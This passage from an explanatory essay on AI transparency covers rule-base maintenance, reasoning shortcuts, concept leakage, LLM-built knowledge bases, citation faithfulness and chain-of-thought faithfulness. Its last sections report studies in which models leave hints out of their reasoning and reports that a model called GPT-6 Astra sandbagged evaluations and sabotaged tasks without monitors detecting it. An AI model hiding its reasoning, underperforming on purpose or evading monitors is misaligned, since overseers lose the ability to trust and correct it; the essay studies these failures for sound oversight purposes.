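People in these experiments saw a handful of lines for a few minutes. The best-known account of professionals who depend on thousands of rules comes from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker. Its customers could combine many components, and some orders contained incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. In 1979, a group at Carnegie Mellon University began XCON, an expert system that checked and completed these orders and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets.

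In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes the handover as he saw it from DEC. The system arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules. DEC's maintenance group was mostly engineers without AI expertise, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain the system themselves, and by then it had around 1,000 rules. DEC later gave new maintainers of its expert systems a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

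Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They judged its performance satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME. Reading each rule once would not have been enough to find the errors, because one rule's effect can depend on what others have already done, and 6,200 rules form over 19 million pairs.

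Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), who were outsiders, were blunter in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, calling the maintenance problem "a nightmare". They blamed it largely on large rule bases usually not specifying what each rule is for, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN, which had about 400 rules. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules and let people specialise.

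Wright and colleagues were promoting a rival approach, which they had used in their own program, PROSE. It configured telephone equipment for AT&T, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote its knowledge base as descriptions of products and constraints on them, in a language related to those behind OWL. One constraint is that two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots, so the number of one kind can be at most seven minus the number of the other. The software caught many contradictions automatically. Product experts could read the statements with a little help, and they often corrected misunderstandings when they went through the statements with the developers.

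This suggests that the form of the statements matters as well as their number, though it is the developers' impression, which they did not test. Even in PROSE, some constraints came from the physical design, some from the factory's costs and some from marketing decisions. The reason for the slot constraint is fairly plain, but an expert could not work out all the others from the structure of the product.

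XCON is better evidence about change than about undetected errors, because none of these accounts includes a count of the mistakes that maintainers missed while reading. The accounts also don't show that rules were a poor choice, since many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed.

### Language models as explainers and auditors

If people struggle to read large knowledge bases, language models might read them instead, or help people read them. *VSPO* (2025) deals with mismatches between the formal statements about a class and its English definition, like the one in line 1 of the film example. Standard reasoners typically miss these. The researchers planted such mismatches in existing ontologies by leaving out, adding or misusing statements, and trained a language model to write questions that would expose them. A person can answer a question like "Is an animal that eats nothing a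 herbivore?" without knowing how OWL treats "only".

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) compared ontologies with a language model as ways to check AI agents that work with knowledge graphs. The researchers introduced faults into the agents' work. The expert-curated ontologies caught none of the faults that changed the meaning and few of those that swapped one value for another of the same type. Flagging items at random, at the same rate, would have caught many of both. One ontology written by a language model caught 25.7% of the changes of meaning, but it also raised the most false alarms. A language model acting as a judge caught all 41 changes of meaning that it assessed.

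The judge had an advantage because it knew the question the agent was supposed to answer, and a statement can fit an ontology's classes but still answer the wrong question. A perfect score on 41 planted faults is also consistent with missing up to about 7% of such faults, and real faults may be less obvious.

In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), a program used the terms of an ontology to learn logical descriptions of the questions that a question-answering system gets right or wrong, and ChatGPT put these descriptions into plain English. Survey participants read the explanation and predicted whether the system could answer each of 20 questions. The majority was right on 16, which is better than guessing, but a majority can be right when many individuals are wrong. The researchers had also picked only questions for which the learned description gave the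 correct prediction. The survey therefore tested whether people could apply a correct explanation and gave them no chance to notice a wrong one.

The researchers traced some of the mistakes to ChatGPT's wording, which did not always match the logical description exactly. In those cases, people read a clear sentence that differed slightly in meaning from what the program had learned. They could not have noticed the difference without the original description, which the rewording was meant to save them from having to read.

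Language models may also find errors that human experts have made. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's decisions about which concepts to mark as "required" with those of human annotators. The annotators reviewed the 16 disagreements alongside the model's detailed reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the model had found oversights. That may be true, but the annotators knew which answers came from the model, and its reasoning may have persuaded some of them whether or not it was right. A fairer test would have given them equally detailed reasons for both answers without revealing the source. The review also covered only disagreements, so it could not find errors that both the model and the annotators had made.

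## Explicit rules applied to learned concepts

A clerk entered Ana's income, and a physician told MYCIN about a patient's drinking, so in both cases a person supplied the facts for the rules. Entering the contents of a video or a page of handwriting this way would be too slow, so some systems use a neural network to predict a few named concepts from the raw input. Explicit rules or a further model then derive an answer from those concepts.

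### From an image to an answer

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning are called neuro-symbolic. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving system as an example. It has one rule for stopping:

```
stop if red_light or pedestrian
```

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| What goes in | An image from a dashboard camera |
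| What passes from the network to the rule | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2, green light 0.1 |
| What comes out | Stop, with probability 0.92 |

The numbers in the middle row are the network's probabilities for each concept. If the system treats the concepts as independent, the chance that the image has neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which leaves 0.92 for "stop". More generally, the probability of an answer is the total probability of the concept combinations for which the rules give that answer. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic language based on Prolog, calculates probabilities this way.

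Developers usually train such a system using only the correct final answers, here "stop" or "go" for each image, because labelling every concept in every image costs much more. Training adjusts the network until the rules give the correct answers, but the training data doesn't mark which images contain pedestrians.

A concept bottleneck model has the same layout, but its developers label the concepts and usually use a learned model instead of hand-written rules to get from the concepts to the answer. It is called a bottleneck because the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. For example, a model might use measurements of a patient's movements to predict "increased tremors", and use that to predict Parkinson's disease. A doctor could then look at the value for tremors to see what the diagnosis is based on.

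### Right answers from wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut, a term from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), is a set of wrong concepts from which the rules still derive the right answers. For example, the exclusive-or rule takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that learns to read handwritten bits from these answers alone could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and still get every answer right.

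| True bits | Bits the network reads | Correct exclusive-or | System's exclusive-or | Correct AND | System's AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The network misreads every bit, but all four exclusive-or answers are correct. More training examples would not help, because these four rows are the only possible cases. The mistake appears when an engineer connects the same network to an AND rule, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. Half of the answers are now wrong, although both rules are correct.

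In the driving system, a network can treat pedestrians as red lights because the car must stop for both, and the car still stops whenever it should. But if a company reused the network in an autonomous ambulance and added a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would also drive on when there were people in the road.

The mistake also affects the car's explanations, because when the car stops for a pedestrian, it will report a red light that isn't there. An engineer could prove from the rules that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not cover a real pedestrian whom the network fails to recognise. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) adds that shortcuts interfere with debugging and with attempts to correct a model by changing its concept values.

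Readable rules therefore don't guarantee what their terms refer to. McDermott's warning about names concerned programmers who read too much into their own labels. Here the developers may have a clear idea of a pedestrian, but training on "stop" and "go" doesn't convey it to the network. An inspector can compare the stopping rule with traffic law word by word and find no fault in it, even if the network has learned a different concept of a pedestrian.

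### How shortcuts arise and how to count them

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) traced shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design.

The rules allow shortcuts when different combinations of concepts give the same answer. Exclusive-or gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still answers correctly. If the rule added the bits instead, the answers for these pairs would be 0 and 2, and the same network would get both wrong.

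Gaps in the data have a similar effect. Suppose a network learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

A change in the training objective can rule out some of the remaining shortcuts. For instance, developers can require a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts, which is hard if the first network labels both a 2 and a 5 as "4". A network that reads each digit separately also has fewer possible shortcuts than one that reads a whole pair at once.

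To count the shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues consider every way of assigning a predicted combination of concepts to each true one, and keep those that give the right answer throughout the training data. If the data include every combination and the network could learn any assignment, the number that remain is

n₁^n₁ × n₂^n₂ × …

where n₁ is the number of combinations that lead to the first answer, n₂ the number that lead to the second, and so on. Two-bit exclusive-or has two combinations for each answer, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, one of them correct. If the network has to read each bit separately, only the correct reading and the swap are left. With three bits there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 assignments, but a single network that reads the bits one at a time can learn only the correct one, since swapping all three changes the answer. For a real driving dataset with 21 concepts,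 the formula gives a number with over 900 digits.

The count covers the mistakes that the training answers would allow, but it doesn't measure how likely a network is to make them. It is also hard to calculate for larger problems. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Developers can use approximate counting programs instead.

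### What happened in tests

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Semantic Loss uses the rules as a penalty during training, and a neural network produces the final answer. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

The first tests used three-bit exclusive-or and sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. Among runs that gave nearly perfect answers, all the exclusive-or networks and 83% to 100% of the addition networks, depending on the system, had learned a shortcut. None of the networks learned one when the researchers made them treat each bit or digit separately.

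That remedy was not enough when the training data left out most pairs of digits. In the next test, the training data paired odd digits only with odd ones and even digits only with even ones. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that misreads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 still gets all four sums right. The table shows how well the systems recognised the digits, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

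| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| A reward for using all ten digits equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstruction of the images | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the systems still scored between 85 and 99 on the sums. The labels for 4 and 9 mostly failed when used alone, although they should have been enough in principle, because fixing those two digits determines all the others. A remedy that removes every shortcut in theory may still not lead training to the right concepts.

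Training on several tasks at once worked much better. The researchers used the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With sums alone, a network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. With products alone, it can read 2 as any digit, because 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. Training on both tasks rules out both mistakes, and the concept scores rose to at least 98 for all three systems. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and separates the ones that the original task confuses. For a car, pedestrians and red lights would have to call for different actions in the second task.

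The last test used real driving scenes and DeepProbLog.

| Training | F1 score for actions | F1 score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels improved concept predictions by 21 points but made action predictions about 3 points worse. They also required people to label 21 concepts in each of about 16,000 images, or some 336,000 labels. Annotators often wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

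The score of 39.4 overstates the damage from shortcuts, because even a network trained only to recognise the concepts reached 60.3. That network's errors probably come from difficult images and bad labels. The gap of 21 points is still large for a system whose explanations consist of these concepts.

### Warnings and cheaper remedies

Developers who cannot label all the training images can label a smaller set for testing and compare those labels with the network's concepts. Concept collapse, one measure for this comparison, detects networks that merge different concepts into one, but it would miss the swapped bits because they remain distinct.

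Developers can also get some warning of shortcuts without any concept labels by training several networks on the same task and checking whether they agree about the concepts. In the two-bit case, some networks should learn the correct reading and others the swap, so their average prediction would be close to 50% for each bit. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that such disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, but agreement does not rule them out, because all the networks may have learned the same one. The method multiplies the computation needed for training, and it identifies doubtful concepts without correcting them.

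Recent work tries to use very few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that reconstruction and similar remedies fail on harder tasks, and proposes prototypes, typical examples that give the network a reference point for each concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit. In the exclusive-or case, a single labelled 0 would contradict the swap. Using so few labels depends on images of the same concept having similar internal representations in the network. This is easier to achieve for digits than for pedestrians, who may be on bicycles or half hidden behind a van.

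Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead changed how the rules connect to the network, by encoding rules and constraints together in one matrix. They found that how developers join the two makes a considerable difference. But *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already shown that, in general, final answers alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts, so any remedy needs additional information or assumptions.

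### Concepts that carry extra information

Even when a network is trained on labelled concepts and predicts them correctly, its outputs can carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves do not contain. This is called concept leakage, and it can happen because the network usually outputs a number such as 0.03 rather than a plain "no".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct value for both was "no" for every remaining image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities from the first. It should have been right 50% of the time, since half the digits were odd, but it was right 69% of the time.

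The first network was never trained to tell odd digits from even ones, but its probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. One image might get 0.001 for "is 4" and another 0.02. The second network learned to use these differences to tell odd from even. Anyone who read the model in terms of its concepts would conclude that it judged whether a digit was odd by checking whether it was a 4 or a 5, even though the collection contained no 4s or 5s.

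Another experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The model had places for only two of the concepts. Its answers were scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Its numbers for the two concepts also contained information about the third, and each could predict the third with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

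Mahinpei and colleagues tried three fixes, and all of them failed. First, they trained the concepts before the final task, as in the experiment with odd and even digits. Second, they gave the model extra, unnamed values to hold whatever the named concepts left out, but the missing concept did not reliably end up there. Third, they removed the correlations between concepts, but could still predict each concept from the values meant for the others, because uncorrelated values can depend on each other in more complicated ways.

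### Measuring and reducing leakage

Leakage often makes the answers better and doesn't make them worse, so accuracy tests will not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". A reader can then no longer take that value as the probability that the person is young, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out.

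Several recent measures compare the network's values with the true concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's value for it, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information between two of these variables. In the experiment with odd and even digits, the true concepts never varied, so I(C; Y) was 0. An accuracy of 69% means that the two probabilities together provided at least 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether a digit is odd.

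The simplest remedy is to round each value to "yes" or "no" before the next step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. After rounding, the system can no longer distinguish a near-certain red light from a doubtful one, and its accuracy may fall. In the experiment with the missing concept, correctly rounded values would have reduced the AUC from 0.999 to at most 0.875, because the rest came from leakage. Rounding also does not remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

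*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each in a single training run. Higher scores mean more leakage.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, with several numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
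| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks by far the best, but it scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A reader can understand the concepts, but the model fails Smith's second condition because they play no part in producing the answer. An inspector could detect this by changing the concept values by hand and checking whether the answer changes.

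A low leakage score would not rule out a reasoning shortcut either. In the exclusive-or case, a swapped bit carries exactly as much information as the true one, so both kinds of leakage would be zero even though every bit is wrong. A network that answers "no" to "is 4" and "is 5" for every image in Mahinpei's collection has perfect concept accuracy but may still leak. An inspector therefore has to test for both faults, and both tests require a set of images labeled with the true concepts.

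## Knowledge bases and written reasoning in language models

In a concept bottleneck model, an inspector at least knows where each concept should be, but a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, has no set place for each concept. It learns to continue text, and what it has learned about Vienna or kidney disease is spread over billions of weights. It can still be paired with readable statements. Researchers can question the model and store its answers as a knowledge base, developers can give it statements to answer from, and users can have it write out its reasoning before it answers. Whether these statements help an inspector depends on whether they meet Smith's causal condition, that the readable text plays a part in producing the output. The obvious test is to change the text and see whether the output changes.

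### Questioning a model until it fills a knowledge base

GPTKB is a series of knowledge bases made entirely from the answers of OpenAI's language models. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. A program prompted the model for facts about one subject, in the form of subject-relation-object triples. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and one triple gave his affiliation as MIT. The program then used the model to identify which objects were names of particular things, and prompted it for facts about each. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. After ten rounds, it merged relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and did the same for classes.

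Anyone can browse or query the resulting knowledge graph. *Epistemic Twins*, a 2026 preprint that argues for such symbolic copies, points out that benchmarks and studies of a network's weights can find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A large collection of the model's open-ended answers may contain claims the experimenter did not expect. For example, in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it "knew" any individual persons. It answered that it did not, but the second version of GPTKB has entries for 1.2 million people.

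Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented that version in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) presented a third in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*.

| | First GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Things described | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
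| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Sampled triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |
| Judge | A language model with search results | A language model with search results | People with search results |

The bottom rows exaggerate the improvement. In the first version, the judge marked a triple true only if one of five short search results supported it. It called another 61% plausible and only 7% false, and many of the plausible triples may well be true. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked just 200 triples, so the actual share of true triples could be from about 90% to 97%. An automatic judge put it at 92.8% for 1,000 triples.

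That second figure also depends on how much information the judge is given. GPTKB 2.0 attaches a short description to each thing, so that a reader can tell Munich the city from *Munich* the film. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (*GPTKB 2.0*, 2026) withheld the subject's description from the automatic judge, the share of triples judged true fell to 80%. The triples were no less accurate, but the subject's name alone was often not enough to tell what they were about.

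The audit of v1.5 contrasts its 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. The comparison is not quite fair, because MMLU offers a choice of answers to questions that people considered worth asking, whereas GPTKB requires the model to produce facts about millions of obscure things.

### One-way marriages

The first GPTKB contains 318,000 triples about spouses, but only 8,000 of them have a matching triple in the other direction. In v1.5 the share with a match was 16%. To check whether the program had failed to collect the missing triples, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded in only one direction and prompted GPT-4.1 directly for the other. It gave the right person 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and an invented person the other 78% of the time.

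In an ordinary knowledge base, a reasoner could supply every missing triple using the single rule that if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X. The model evidently does not apply such a rule reliably. A triple in GPTKB is therefore evidence that the model will produce that fact when prompted about its subject, but not that it will produce what the fact entails. The graph made these gaps in the model's answers easy to find and count.

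### What the extraction adds

Other oddities in GPTKB come from the way researchers built it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not verify. The object was wrong in 32 of them, as when William McKinley, a president who died in 1901, appeared as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The remaining nine had relations that made little sense, such as one that gave a television series' number in a film database as its "method". These nine errors most likely came from the program merging relations that only looked alike, rather than from the model.

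The prompt also affects how many facts the model gives. It suggested a number based on how well known the subject was, and 860,000 entities in the first GPTKB have 10 triples each. It seems unlikely that the model could produce only 10 facts about each of so many different subjects. Before the third version, GPTKB 2.0, added steps to separate things that share a name and merge different names for the same thing, the method produced 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21.

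Such effects make conclusions about bias risky. GPTKB v1.5 records 1.16 females for every male, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI had deliberately adjusted the model. But only about 22% of the people in it have a recorded gender. The first GPTKB also had more female than male entries under "gender", 15,000 against 8,000, yet a count based on first names found more men, 47% against 37%. The model may generate a gender entry more often for women. GPTKB 2.0 has 70,000 males and 34,000 females. Both the model and the method had changed, so these totals can't show which change reversed the ratio.

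Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested how much the result depends on chance. They restricted the method to a single topic, such as ancient Babylon, and ran it ten times on GPT-4.1-mini with the same settings. Each run stopped by itself after finding about 1,670 named things. On average, two runs shared a third of all the names they found between them, which is about half of each run's names if the runs are the same size. Runs agreed more on well-known things, and many of the mismatches were different wordings of the same name.

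Some other models never finished. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 named things connected with Babylon, including Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Another model, Teuken, kept adding a syllable to a king's name and treating each new name as a different person. The size of such a knowledge base is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

GPTKB also fails the causal test. Deleting the triple about Bush and MIT would not change the model's answer, because the triple only records the model's output. Hu and colleagues accordingly describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of the model's beliefs, and they acknowledge that its triples have no references. The website offers what its makers call provenance, but this only records how the program reached an entry and decided which Munich it meant. It contains no evidence that the fact is true, which an editor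 checking a source in Wikidata would look for.

### Graphs distilled from documents

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by extracting a graph from documents they have chosen. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 80 million weights on an expert-curated starter graph and medical papers about diabetes. They then extracted new triples from the network and compared them with triples from Qwen3-32B, a general language model about 400 times larger.

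| | GraphMERT | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.8% | 40.2% |
| FActScore after cleaning the graph | 76.9% | 55.6% |
| ValidityScore | 68.7% | 43.0% |

FActScore, which other researchers developed for long generated texts, measures factual accuracy as the share of a text's individual claims that a trusted source supports. ValidityScore measures whether the triples use relations as the ontology intends. The triple "aspirin, treats, diabetes" would be valid because it connects a drug to a disease, but it is false.

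GraphMERT did much better than the larger model on both measures, though about three in ten of its triples still failed on each. These scores are not comparable with GPTKB's 94.5%, which came from different subjects and different judges. Belova and colleagues warn against using graphs from language models in any high-stakes field. One comparison in one branch of medicine is weak evidence for so broad a warning, although GPTKB's invented spouses are another reason for caution.

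A clearer advantage is that an inspector can trace each GraphMERT triple to a passage in a paper. The inspector still has to read the passage, and it may not fully support the triple, because GraphMERT also draws on what it has learned internally and its designers wanted it to connect ideas from across the whole collection.

### Giving a model statements to answer from

A graph can influence a language model's answers through retrieval. A program searches the graph for statements relevant to the question, places them in the prompt and has the model write an answer, often with citations. Retrieval works the same way with documents. Developers use it to supply facts that are too recent or too specialised for the model to have learned in training.

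A language model with access to a knowledge base doesn't always base its answers on retrieved statements. *KnowledGPT* (2023) describes a system that lets the model answer alone if the system judges that no search is needed or the search finds too little. Users therefore need to know whether a particular answer drew on the knowledge base or came from the model alone. In *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* (2023), Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues argue that systems should track the source of every piece of data behind an output. They cite a proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, for an "Oh yeah?" button in browsers that would display reasons to trust a page. A similar button for a language model could show which statements were in the prompt, but not which of them the model relied on.

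Suppose the benefits office sets up an assistant of this kind. It retrieves the sentence "The income limit is 1,000 a month" and writes that Ana, who earns 900, is under the limit, with a citation to the regulation. The citation is correct, since the sentence supports the answer. But the model may have learned the limit in training and added the citation afterwards. To check, an inspector could change the retrieved sentence to "850 a month" and run the question again. If the assistant still writes that Ana is under the limit, its answer does not depend on the regulation it cites.

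In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations, where the cited document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the model actually relied on that document. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A reader could have checked each of these against its source and found no error.

When a retrieved statement contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six language models over 1,200 questions and gave them documents containing altered answers. When a model would have answered correctly without the document, it adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time. It was less likely to do so if the false answer was far from the truth, and more likely if it had been unsure of its own answer.

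These results are from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The results suggest that retrieved text often determines the answer, which helps inspection but also lets a poisoned entry corrupt the answer. In the other cases, the model relied on what it had learned in training, so correcting the document would not have corrected the answer.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models write several paragraphs of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Unlike a GPTKB triple, this text can affect the output, because the model takes in everything it has written so far when it produces the next word. But the model's internal calculations may also use parts of the question that the reasoning doesn't mention.

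In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a few worked examples, arranged so that the right answer in the examples was always (A). In another version, the user suggested an answer. Both changes pulled the models towards wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. The others gave reasons related to the question, so a reader could not have told from them what had changed the answer.

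Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option or an answer key hidden in the question's data. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

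| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that mentioned the hint, on average | 25% | 39% |

These rates are much higher than one in 426, though the hints and counting methods differed. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for picking a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to pick that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time.

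If a hint changes a model's answer and the trace leaves it out, the trace is incomplete, but the reasoning it does contain may also have influenced the answer. The test uses only hints that researchers chose, and models may leave out other influences more or less often.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has long used written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour, usually with a monitor, a second program that reads the traces. Its measure of how well this can work is called monitorability. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition: the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness, since a trace could reveal a forbidden action and still give a false reason for it.

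According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitorability is lower in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline appears at most output lengths, according to the company's technical report, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on OpenAI's test of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with more control over its reasoning can more easily keep something out of it.

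When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that the company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. From this it infers that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, because a model that needs many written steps to solve a problem is less able to leave them out. However, the lower scores on OpenAI's standard tests do not depend on any instruction to evade.

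The design of the network may make reasoning harder to read in future models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a looped network, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This lets it do more work without writing anything down. Forkast blames this design for Astra's less legible reasoning. The experts in Fortune's article were more careful, and worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on this.

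OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. They could look inside the network, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do when they study internal representations that a model can put into words. The causal condition applies to these representations too.

### What readers can still learn from an unfaithful trace

An unfaithful trace can still contain a visible mistake. If the assistant's reasoning about Ana includes the claim that 900 is above the limit of 1,000, an official should distrust the answer, whatever produced it. Traces that reveal misbehaviour are useful for the same reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports OpenAI's claim that reading them has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. It also mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable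 but "fragile". A trace with no visible problem is much weaker evidence than one with a visible problem.

How much weaker depends partly on how many traces there are. If a model mentions an improper influence in a share p of the cases where it has one, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of n traces reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten affected traces reveals the influence. An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever follows such hints is therefore likely to find out, even though most of the traces don't mention them. At a rate of 2%, like the upper limit in the reward experiment, the chance with ten traces is only 18%, and it takes about 35 traces to reach an even chance. The independence assumption also makes these estimates optimistic, because a model that leaves out an influence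 once may do so for a reason that applies every time.

Ana is in a worse position than the auditor because she has only one decision and one trace. Even at the higher rate, there is a 75% chance that the trace would not mention the influence.

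## Criteria that separate a transparent system from one that only works

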